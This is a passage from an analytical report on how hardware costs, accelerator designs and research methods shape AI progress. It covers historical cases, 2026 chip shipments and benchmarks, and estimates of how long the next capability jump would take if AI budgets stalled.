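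Neither led to the AI breakthrough its supporters had hoped for. Ordinary workstations soon ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s. Thinking Machines, which made another parallel computer of the period, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after it lost funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Specialised computers had little time to pay for themselves. At the pace Nordhaus found for the decade after 1985, a machine that offered ten times as much computing per dollar as its rivals would have lost its lead in about three years. Hooker cites a later estimate that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. Today's AI chips are improving more slowly, so the same lead would last almost nine years, which is one reason specialised designs may do better now.

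Even a lasting drop in the price of Lisp machines might not have revived symbolic AI. A faster computer applies the same rules faster, but people still have to write more rules before the program can handle anything new. A neural network can use the extra computation to learn from more examples, so faster hardware removed an obstacle to progress. In symbolic AI, the harder problem was probably getting enough knowledge into the program.

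### Statistics from several fields

Grace's report looks beyond a few famous machines, comparing hardware and software progress in chess, Go, physics simulation, machine learning and several kinds of mathematical problem. She concludes that gains from better algorithms have been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware, so hardware provided roughly half to two-thirds of the total. Her data are noisy, and AI Impacts notes that nobody has updated them since 2013, so they miss nearly all of the rise of neural networks.

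Thompson and colleagues instead compare performance with computing power in five fields. They fit a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase brings the same gain.

| Field | Gain from 10× the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
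| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

NOAA, the US weather agency, increased its computing power by about 48% a year, which is tenfold in about six years. If a flat budget had left it relying only on hardware that improved 30% a year, each third-of-a-degree improvement in its forecasts would probably have taken nearly nine years instead of about six.

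The percentages are much harder to interpret. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same decades will fit each other closely, even if neither affects the other. Weather forecasters gained satellites, more measurements and better equations while buying faster computers, and the regression can't separate these improvements from computing power. This probably explains much of why computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess performance, while Grace attributes only about half of the progress to hardware.

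Thompson and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that engineers have tested cause and effect directly. NOAA, for example, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying. Thompson and colleagues also argue that organisations wouldn't have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments are persuasive that computing improves results, but neither supports a particular percentage.

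Some of the estimates also rest on very little data. The protein-folding figure comes from five models, because only a handful of about 200 papers gave enough information to work out their computing use. The oil figure covers one company because the researchers dropped three others whose data were too sparse or looked unreliable. The oil figure also leaves out the long-term trend, so it doesn't mean that computing explains 85% of all improvement in drilling.

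More importantly, computing power and performance rose together in most of these fields. They can indicate what a field might lose if computing stopped growing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether cheaper computing could restart a field that had stalled for another reason.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker cites the long wait for neural networks as an example of what she calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest case is the analytical engine, which Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In theory it could have carried out any kind of computation, but he never built it, partly because he couldn't get precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when electronics could make them work.

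If Hooker is right, cheaper computing will help some ideas far more than others. Modern accelerators are extremely good at multiplying matrices. She describes capsule networks, which are designed to recognise objects even when they are rotated. They use some unusual operations that run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Making GPUs ten times cheaper would do little for such a method. It could even prolong a stall if researchers stuck to what ran well on existing chips while progress depended on something else.

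The main objection is that nobody knows what would have happened with different hardware, which Hooker concedes is hard to model. A method that runs badly on every available chip may be a neglected breakthrough or a dead end, and researchers can't easily tell which. Neural networks eventually succeeded, so people now regard them as an idea that was held back by hardware.

The history of neural networks also suggests that an idea's success doesn't depend only on luck. Manufacturers designed GPUs for games, but researchers found a way to run neural networks on them, and manufacturers later added circuits for matrix arithmetic. A good enough idea can therefore change the hardware, although this took decades, and Hooker could fairly reply that the delay supports her argument.

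In 2020 she also doubted that making neural networks ever larger would remain worthwhile, and thought the next breakthrough might need a different combination of hardware and methods. Large networks have improved enormously since then on GPUs and TPUs. That is evidence against her doubts about scaling, but it doesn't rule out that another approach would have done better with equal investment.

### What a few cases can support

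Choosing examples after the fact can make progress look far faster than it usually is. Grace's report gives an example involving programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. In regular competitions, their performance improved by 5 to 15% a year. But a researcher who wanted to illustrate rapid progress had collected individual problems, and the time needed to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Another problem in his collection was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year he listed.

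Stories about hardware reviving AI have the same bias. Historians have good reasons to study neural networks, but nobody keeps a list of the methods that became a thousand times cheaper to run and still made no progress. If we count neural networks as a revival, and chess and symbolic AI as cases without one, the success rate is one in three. Even if these three were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

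We can't estimate from history how likely a revival is, but we can learn from the case of neural networks. They took off because extra computation improved their results and because suitable data arrived within a few years of the hardware. Researchers facing a stall could check whether a neglected method has the same advantages. It would be a good sign if the method kept improving in small experiments as they gave it more computing power.

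Predicting which method will benefit from new hardware is harder. Raina and colleagues recognised in 2009 that GPUs could transform deep learning, but they expected the gains to come from unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data. Three years later, AlexNet learned from hand-labelled photographs instead.

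## Can a new kind of accelerator bring a sudden gain?

A new kind of accelerator could make some AI work several times cheaper within a year or two. Nvidia's latest GPUs have already done this for AI agents that work through long tasks. A sudden tenfold fall in the cost of training is much less likely, because most of the unusual designs aim to reduce a delay that mainly affects inference, and the chip is only part of a developer's costs.

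### Why chips wait for data

A language model writes one token at a time. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues at the cloud company DigitalOcean explain that, for each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far.

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, runs on one H100. The chip reads memory at 3.4 terabytes per second, so reading the weights for each token takes about 21 milliseconds. Each token also requires roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without skipping zeros, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip is calculating for about 0.3% of the time.

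Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it in computing every user's next token. In this example, reading and arithmetic would take equally long with about 300 users. But each user needs a separate cache, and the H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. That leaves 10 gigabytes for all the caches, which a few long conversations would fill.

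Reading a prompt is much more efficient, because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them. Training works the same way, so both depend mainly on arithmetic speed. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) combines arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency in one model to calculate how fast a system can write at each cost per token. Faster answers generally cost more per token, since fewer users can share the hardware.

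Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing the two shows how much memory matters. The H200 produces text up to 1.9 times as fast on a 70-billion-weight model, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. This gain doesn't show up in FLOP/s, which is the same for both chips.

In training, well-tuned systems typically reach 35–50% of their chips' peak speed, and poorly tuned ones can fall to 10–20%. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A better-balanced chip with the same peak speed would therefore be at most two to three times as fast as a well-tuned system, even if it ran at its peak all the time.

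Better software can capture some of that gain on existing chips. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports that H100 utilisation rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 when training a GPT-3-sized model with 16-bit numbers. A start-up that set out in January 2024 to double the H100's training speed would have lost much of its advantage by December.

### How the main designs work

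Google's TPU and similar chips are built around large grids of multipliers. Each multiplier passes numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip can use a number many times without fetching it again or reading a new instruction for each step. These chips can perform poorly on other operations, such as those in capsule networks. TPUs also use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as GPUs, so memory causes much the same delays when a model generates answers.

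Groq and Cerebras instead keep the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. A Groq chip can read its own memory at about 80 terabytes per second, ten times the B200's rate, but holds only about 230 megabytes, according to Caballo Compute's *InferBench*, an unofficial source. The 70-gigabyte model would fill about 300 of these chips, leaving no room for conversations. Users get very fast answers, but the owner has to buy and connect hundreds of chips. Cerebras avoids many of these connections by making one processor from a whole silicon wafer, but TSMC had to develop a special manufacturing process for it. SRAM is hard to shrink, so neither company can easily fit much more into the same area.

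Some companies, such as d-Matrix, put arithmetic circuits in or right beside the memory so that data hardly has to move. This saves energy, because fetching data from far away uses far more energy than fetching it from nearby. But the circuits take up space that could have held more data. The savings are also smaller in training, where an ordinary chip already uses each number many times after fetching it.

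Taalas goes furthest and builds a particular model's weights into the circuits. The chip never has to fetch the weights, but it can't run a different model or be used for training, which changes the weights. If such a chip could run its model for a tenth of what a GPU costs to run it, newer models on ordinary GPUs would match that saving in 12 to 17 months, because the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. Making the chip would take up part of that time.

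A stall would improve the prospects of such chips. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the same tenfold advantage would last almost three and a half years. Developers could use the cheap answers for longer reasoning or synthetic data, though the model on the chip would never improve.

Another approach is to let one group of chips read prompts and another write answers. Designs that use different hardware for the two jobs can produce 1.8 to 2.5 times as much, according to research cited in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026). Nvidia announced a chip for reading prompts, Rubin CPX, in September 2025, but operators can also split the work between identical GPUs using software alone. Splitting the work requires moving the caches from one group to the other, and an owner who buys too many chips of one kind will leave some idle. *AgentX*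 (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested one such split on AMD's MI355X and found that it produced slightly more text under heavy load, but users waited much longer for answers to begin.

### What was on sale by late 2026

Of these designs, only TPUs were clearly selling in very large numbers. Broadcom, which helps Google design them and coordinates production, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter (Josh You, Epoch AI, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, so the average chip was also about 20% more powerful.

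Epoch AI converts computing power to H100 equivalents using peak 8-bit speed, which, as noted above, doesn't account for better memory. The same data set covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs, TPUs, and Amazon's and Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that these provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, so Groq, Cerebras, d-Matrix, Taalas and all other makers combined must provide only a small share.

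The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to ship 8–9 million TPUs in 2027 and 16–18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will together seek about 26 million in 2028 and 2029, most of the 30–33 million he expects Google to ship in those years. Because these forecasts depend so heavily on two customers, they would be much lower if AI spending stalled.

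Google is also making its chips more specialised. In November it announced one variant for confidential work and another for requests with very long contexts, both due in 2027. Both are reconfigurations of existing chips, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*, so they are unlikely to bring a large jump in basic computing power.

Other large companies were at earlier stages. Meta was moving towards production shipments of its own accelerator and OpenAI was preparing its second, according to Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia*. Racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, began earning revenue for server makers in September, but 聯合新聞網's *AI 算力需求再升級 ODM 四雄營運添柴火* reports that analysts still expected far more Blackwell racks to ship in the fourth quarter.

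Large buyers are interested in the start-ups' ideas. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and in May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly discussing a purchase from Fractile, which also keeps memory and arithmetic on the same piece of silicon. Neither deal shows how much cheaper the technology makes AI, since Nvidia may have paid partly to keep Groq's technology from competitors.

### Measured gains and makers' claims

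The largest published gains come from comparing two generations of Nvidia GPUs running AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each adding to its context, so its cache grows very large.

| Comparison | Measure | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H200 | Agents per chip, calculated | 8× | Epoch AI |
| GB300 and H200 | Agents per chip, tested on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41× | Artificial Analysis' test |
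| GB300 and H200 | Agents per megawatt, same test | 24× | Artificial Analysis' test |
| B300 and H100 | Performance per dollar on Qwen3.5 | 12× | Quilici and colleagues |
| GB300 and GB200 | Performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 2.3× | SemiAnalysis |
| Blackwell Ultra and Hopper | Cost reduction | up to 35× | Nvidia's claim |

Nvidia's 35-fold figure appears in a company post by Eassa, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*. The Blackwell Ultra family includes the B300 and GB300, and the Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200. Buyers are unlikely to get an "up to" figure in ordinary use, even when it comes from an outside firm's data.

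Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system can no longer answer each one quickly enough. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reproduces figures showing that one GB300 supports 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for one H200.

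Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for this test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that the older chip might have more room for improvement. The power figures count only the GPUs and their memory, not cooling or networks. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed the test with Nvidia. Artificial Analysis says it consulted chip makers, inference companies, developers and buyers. A large gain between generations is still very likely, but 41-fold is a poor estimate of the GB300's lead over a well-tuned H200.

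Performance per dollar is closer to what matters for a developer on a fixed budget. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* is especially informative because it compares two very similar chips. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so if arithmetic speed were the limit, a dollar should buy 1.25 times as much work. The measured gain peaked at 2.31 times. The GB300's larger memory let engineers divide the model among the chips in a way that wouldn't fit on the older system.

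The twelvefold gain over the H100 also comes partly from a switch to 4-bit numbers, which developers can't repeat many times, and it applies to only one model. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that the older H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving few users at once.

There was much less independent evidence about the start-ups' chips. Artificial Analysis welcomes designs that use only on-chip memory, but its first results covered only Nvidia and AMD. Quilici and colleagues also tested Nvidia and AMD chips, and planned to add TPUs later in the year. Without tests on the same models at the same response speed, a very high number of tokens per second from Groq or Cerebras can't be converted into a gain per dollar.

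### Why inference capacity outgrew FLOP/s

By 2026, chips that are much better at inference had changed the world's total AI chip capacity. Epoch AI reported in November that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in capacity for running agents.

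Epoch AI calculated capacity using an index of how many requests each chip can handle at once. The standard request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, so memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips strongly affect the result. Blackwell GPUs made up 50% of peak computing capacity but about 73% of capacity on this measure. Google's seventh-generation TPUs made up another 14%.

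On a logarithmic scale, peak speed accounts for about 63% of the growth in agent capacity. A forecast of how many agents the world could run, based on the FLOP/s trend, would have been too low by a factor of about 1.8 after one year. However, much of the growth on both measures came from buying more chips, so the 4.6-fold increase is not the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys.

The index is also a calculation based on one kind of work. When Epoch AI checked it against real tests of the model Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted. Overestimating every chip by the same proportion wouldn't affect the growth rate, but newer chips usually have less mature software, so the index may overestimate them more and exaggerate the growth.

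Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year unless sales accelerate. By the same index, the gain from the H200 to the GB300 was eightfold, but the gain from the GB300 to Vera Rubin is only about 2.2-fold. This looks more like a large one-off gain followed by smaller ones than a permanently faster trend.

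Such a gain would affect training less. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, so cheaper inference could lower its cost. Pretraining doesn't involve generating answers, so it would benefit mainly from faster arithmetic.

### How much does a tenfold improvement save?

When a new design makes only part of the work cheaper, the rest limits the gain. If that part makes up a share s of the original cost and becomes k times cheaper, then

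total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose accelerators are 60% of a developer's computing cost and become ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original level, so a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computing. That equals about three years of improvement at the usual rate. If the accelerators were free, the gain would still be only 2.5-fold.

A second tenfold improvement in accelerators would raise computing per dollar by only 13%, because they would make up just 13% of the remaining cost after the first.

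| Share of cost that gets cheaper | Twice as cheap | Ten times as cheap | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (Nvidia's share of the $50 billion data centre) | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 60% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 68% (all computing equipment in that data centre) | 1.5× | 2.6× | 3.1× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

Removing high-bandwidth memory from AI chips would cut the cost of computing by much less than it cuts the cost of the chips' components. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But if Nvidia's margin is 75%, components are only a quarter of the chip's price, and memory is about 7% of the cost of the data centre. Eliminating it would let a dollar buy 8% more computing. If the seller also cut the chip's price in proportion to its component costs, a dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much. Both figures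 exclude the cost of whatever replaces the memory.

A careless choice of s can make the formula understate the gain. A chip that did ten times the work with the same price, power use and network connections would also cut the cost of buildings and electricity per operation, so nearly the whole cost per operation would fall tenfold. This is why gains per megawatt can be as valuable as a lower chip price. However, most of the unusual designs would have to achieve this for both training and inference. If only inference became ten times cheaper, and it made up half of a developer's computing bill, the total gain would be 1.8-fold.

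### Will the old trend lines fail?

Some researchers in compute governance, which deals with rules for AI hardware, argue that forecasters should stop extending trends in FLOP/s. They point out that chips don't reach their peak speed in real work, and that chips increasingly differ in what they count as an operation. The start-up FuriosaAI, for example, builds its chip around a larger unit of arithmetic than ordinary matrix multiplication, which may let the chip do more work for each number it fetches. A Groq chip has no high-bandwidth memory, so it would add nothing to a count of such bandwidth, however fast it is.

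They think better design tools and manufacturing could also speed up future progress in ways that past specifications don't reveal. They would forecast each kind of accelerator separately, by identifying its main bottleneck and estimating the effect of removing it. For instance, Cerebras depends on TSMC's capacity to connect the parts of a wafer, while GPUs lose most from low utilisation. New kinds of accelerator also matter to regulators, because US export rules rate chips partly by peak operations multiplied by the number of bits, and an unusual chip could be more useful than its rating implies.

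They are right that FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference capacity, as the 2026 figures confirm. But that doesn't imply that the trend in computing costs is about to break. Engineers have changed chips radically before without breaking it, and the past trend already includes matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory and smaller number formats. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) also describes specialised designs as central to keeping AI performance growing. For the trend to speed up, new designs would have to bring larger or more frequent gains than past ones did.

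A new chip also needs large sales to greatly raise the average performance per dollar of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates this average by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. It rose about 2.5-fold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, or 40% a year. A start-up's chip with ten times the average performance per dollar would raise the average by 9% if it took 1% of spending, and would nearly double it if it took 10%.

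Software makes it hard to reach that share. Even Nvidia's GB200 racks had trouble in their first year. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that they had to be 1.6 times as fast as H100s to justify their higher cost. It also found that nobody was yet using them for the largest training runs, because of breakdowns and immature software. A start-up has fewer programmers and customers than Nvidia to find such faults.

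Tests by Quilici and colleagues show how much software matters. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 per dollar until software improvements in late August put the B200 ahead. On GLM 5.3, they calculate that Nvidia's system would produce cheaper tokens at high response speeds even if the competing chips were free. But with AMD's own software, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 per dollar at some speeds. Much of Nvidia's lead on GLM 5.3 came from software, and competitors can improve theirs.

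Incumbents can also imitate a rival's main advantage. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* includes an August 2026 test of TileRT, software that uses separate programs for reading prompts and writing answers. It tries to give individual users on Nvidia GPUs the very fast answers that Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova are known for. Incumbents can license a rival's technology when buying chips isn't an option, as Nvidia did with Groq.

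A new accelerator also takes time to reach high-volume production. Google began work on TPUs more than a decade before selling them widely outside its cloud business. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that chip factories can switch to new designs easily. This is largely true of designs that use ordinary processes, but not of a wafer-sized processor or an unfamiliar kind of memory. Even an ordinary design has to compete with Nvidia, Google and phone makers for factory capacity.

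The researchers who distrust the trend lines accept that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028, so the disagreement is mostly about later years. Forecasters could reasonably keep the old trend as a central estimate and allow for one-off gains. They also have reason to watch memory and utilisation on ordinary chips at least as closely as new kinds of accelerator, because the largest recent surprise for FLOP-based forecasts came from Nvidia's GPUs.

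### Can AI speed up chip design?

AI could shorten the wait for new accelerators by doing more of the design work. Dally said in 2026 that adapting Nvidia's library of small standard circuits, which its chip designers use, to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. He said the company's tool NVCell, which uses reinforcement learning, now does it overnight on one GPU, with results at least as good in size, power and delay. This is the company's own account, and it covers only one of many design steps.

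Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to cut the whole chip design cycle from about 18 months to a few weeks. Investors evidently find this plausible, since Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two researchers who built Google's chip-layout system AlphaChip, has raised $335 million to automate the full process.

Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, wants AI to propose a chip's basic organisation as well. He argues that human designers explore only 50 to 100 really different options for each generation, and that this is why the whole industry spent years overlooking the benefits of separating prompt-reading from answer-writing. His system asks a language model to propose a mechanism for a design problem, then checks and criticises the result. In 165 trials based on published problems with the solutions removed, it produced a workable idea 95% of the time. About a third of the trials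 led to the published solution, and most of the rest to a valid alternative.

These results are promising evidence that AI can generate ideas for chips. But the models might have seen some of the papers during training, and an idea that works on paper may be useless once it has to work alongside the rest of a chip. The trials ended at the proposal stage, long before a working chip. Sankaralingam himself lists verification and the accuracy of evaluations among the open problems. His prediction that purely human design research will be obsolete within two years goes well beyond the evidence.

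A faster chip design also takes time to manufacture and deploy. Manufacturers have to make the masks used to print the circuits, then process the wafers, package the chips with their memory and test them. Any serious fault means repeating some of these steps. Engineers then need to write software and get thousands of chips to work together reliably, which took over a year for the GB200. AI may help write the software and find faults, but it doesn't speed up wafer processing much.

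The formula for partial savings also applies to time. Suppose design takes 18 months, and manufacturing, testing and installation take another 12. If AI cut design to one month, design would be 18 times faster, but the total would fall only from 30 months to 13, a 2.3-fold improvement. If existing chip factories were full, building a new one would still take four or five years.

Faster design cycles wouldn't necessarily make chips improve faster each year, either. Google used to release a TPU every two years and released two at once in 2026, but a company that releases chips twice as often may improve each one half as much. AI could matter more by making chips cheaper to design. Companies could then afford to make one for a single neglected method or for a model that only a few customers need. In a stall, when models changed slowly, such a chip would stay useful longer and so have more time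 to earn back its cost.

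## How long would the wait for the next capability jump be?

If AI budgets stopped growing, developers would probably need two to five years to raise effective compute tenfold, compared with about one year at recent rates. If cheaper hardware were the only source of progress, they would need about seven years. The wait depends more on research methods than on chips, which is also why some well-known forecasts based on the price of computing were wrong.

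### One model, step by step

The wait for a given rise in effective compute depends on how fast training compute and methods improve together:

years needed = ln(multiple wanted) ÷ [ln(yearly growth of compute) + ln(yearly gain from methods)]

*Slowdown After 2028* puts recent compute growth at 3.55-fold a year, and a common estimate for improvement in methods is threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give combined growth of about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about a year and a hundredfold rise just under two.

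Now suppose budgets freeze, and compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. The logarithm for compute falls from 1.27 to 0.34. The wait then depends on what happens to methods:

- If they keep improving threefold a year, the sum is 0.34 + 1.10 = 1.44, and a tenfold rise takes 1.6 years.
- If they slow in proportion to compute, they keep 0.34 ÷ 1.27, or 27%, of their old growth, which leaves them improving about 1.34-fold a year. The sum is 0.63, and a tenfold rise takes 3.7 years.
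- If they stop improving, only the 0.34 remains, and a tenfold rise takes 6.8 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of compute growth. Each cell gives the years to a tenfold rise, then to a hundredfold one.

| Yearly growth of compute | Methods keep their pace | Methods slow in proportion | Methods stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.7 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 9.4 | 8.8 / 17.6 |
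| 1.4× | 1.6 / 3.2 | 3.7 / 7.3 | 6.8 / 13.7 |
| 1.55× (budgets up 10% a year) | 1.5 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 10.5 |

The wait depends most on the assumption about methods. The wait for a tenfold rise varies more than fourfold across the 1.4× row, but only by a factor of 1.7 down the middle column. How fast methods improved in the past matters less than whether that pace depends on compute. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, as some higher estimates suggest, the wait in the middle case would be 2.4 years instead of 3.7.

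Whitfill and colleagues' model supports the middle column, but only in the long run, because improvement in methods would take time to slow down. If the gap between its pace and its eventual slower pace halves every two years, the first tenfold rise after a freeze takes 1.9 years, the second 2.5 and the third 3.1, with later rises approaching 3.7 years each. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* wouldn't expect obviously slower progress until 2031 or 2032 if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, partly because developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems.

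A full jump may also require more than a hundredfold rise in effective compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a thousandfold rise. A rise that large takes 2.9 years at recent rates, but would take 11 years if the budget were frozen and progress in methods slowed in proportion.

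### What a one-off gain is worth

A one-off gain in computing per dollar can be expressed as years of the ordinary hardware trend:

years of progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln(1.4)

The 2.2-fold gain from accelerators becoming ten times cheaper is equivalent to 2.3 years. Removing profit margins would give a 1.33- to 2.5-fold gain according to the published guesses, equivalent to 0.9 to 2.7 years.

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a fourfold gain from Nvidia's margin alone, which would be worth 4.1 years. A gain that large would require 75% of a data centre's cost to be avoidable margin, but Nvidia's entire share is only about 44%.

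These gains overlap, so their values in years can't simply be added together. Once accelerators cost a tenth as much, sellers have little profit margin left to cut. Competition could also reduce margins before the stall begins. Developers would then use up that gain during the boom, and the slowdown would look even sharper.

A one-off gain in compute also saves less time when methods are improving quickly. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a 2.2-fold gain would equal less than seven months of total progress.

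### From a new chip to a new model

A new chip has to be mass-produced, installed and used in a training run before it affects what a leading model can do. This process has recently taken almost three years.

| Chip | Announced | Leading training system | Model released | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 2022, about 24,000 chips | GPT-4, March 2023 | 34 months |
| H100 | March 2022 | 2024, about 100,000 chips | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 35 months |
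| Blackwell | March 2024 | 2026, 400,000–500,000 chips expected at Abilene | – | – |

The training run is a small part of the wait. *Slowdown After 2028* assumes three and a half months for runs of this kind. Production and installation take much longer. According to Davidson and colleagues, factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but if chip sales double every year, the factories need about 12 months to print as many chips as already exist. Getting the finished cluster to work reliably can add another year, as it did with the GB200.

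On a steady trend, these delays don't make the gaps between jumps any longer. If every chip takes three years to produce a model, chips that come out two years apart still lead to models two years apart. The delay does matter for a new design that nobody had planned for. Suppose that Nvidia announces a chip with a 2.2-fold one-off gain on the day budgets freeze, and that developers can use it three years later:

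- If methods keep their pace, effective compute has already risen tenfold after 1.6 years, so the chip comes too late to help.
- If methods slow in proportion, effective compute has risen 6.6-fold after three years. The chip completes the tenfold rise at once and saves about eight months.
- If methods stop improving, the chip arrives in plenty of time and saves the full 2.3 years, which reduces the wait from 6.8 years to 4.5.

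A new accelerator helps most when progress has slowed the most. The wait for the next capability jump might also be shorter then, since factories would have spare capacity and developers could put the chips in existing data centres. But a developer with little money might replace its old chips more slowly.

### Why a slow improvement could look sudden

Steady progress can be hard to see when a job is useful only if every step goes right, just as it can be in the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a model has an 8% chance of failing at each one, and each tenfold rise in effective compute halves that chance.

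| Rise in effective compute | Chance of an error at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8% | 0.02% |
| 10× | 4% | 1.7% |
| 100× | 2% | 13% |
| 1,000× | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.5% | 61% |

If the rows were 3.7 years apart during a stall, customers would wait over seven years for a system that succeeds only one time in eight. Its success rate would rise to 61% over the next seven years.

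Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared improving computers to a flood rising slowly over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social skills on the peaks. People notice the water only when it reaches somewhere they live. In his own field of computer vision, each tenfold gain in computing power made a different task possible. A computer running at 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) could follow a white line, one at 10 MIPS could track a more complicated patch of an image, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road.

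There can also be a price threshold. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* disputes this. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and a human-level worker could earn several hundred times that. Companies would therefore buy such machines while they were still far more expensive, perhaps a decade before the price fell to $1,000.

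Crossing either threshold could restart growth in spending. If a system became good enough to sell widely, its revenue could pay for larger budgets, and the next tenfold rise might take one year instead of nearly four. Inputs would then grow faster, so progress would actually speed up as well as appear to. But nobody knows in advance which tasks have such thresholds or how far away they are.

Hardware progress isn't perfectly smooth either. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $45,000 with H100s and about $22,000 with Blackwell chips, including the rest of the data centre. A buyer therefore gets a doubling in compute per dollar about every two years, with much smaller gains in between.

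### Moravec, Kurzweil and the price of a brain

For decades, people have used the price of hardware to predict human-level AI. Moravec started with the retina, which he estimated does about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Each detection takes a computer about 100 instructions, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

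In 1998 an individual AI program could use about 500 MIPS, which would have to double between 17 and 18 times to match Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power. He reported that computer performance had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At 18 months per doubling, the wait would be about 26 years. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

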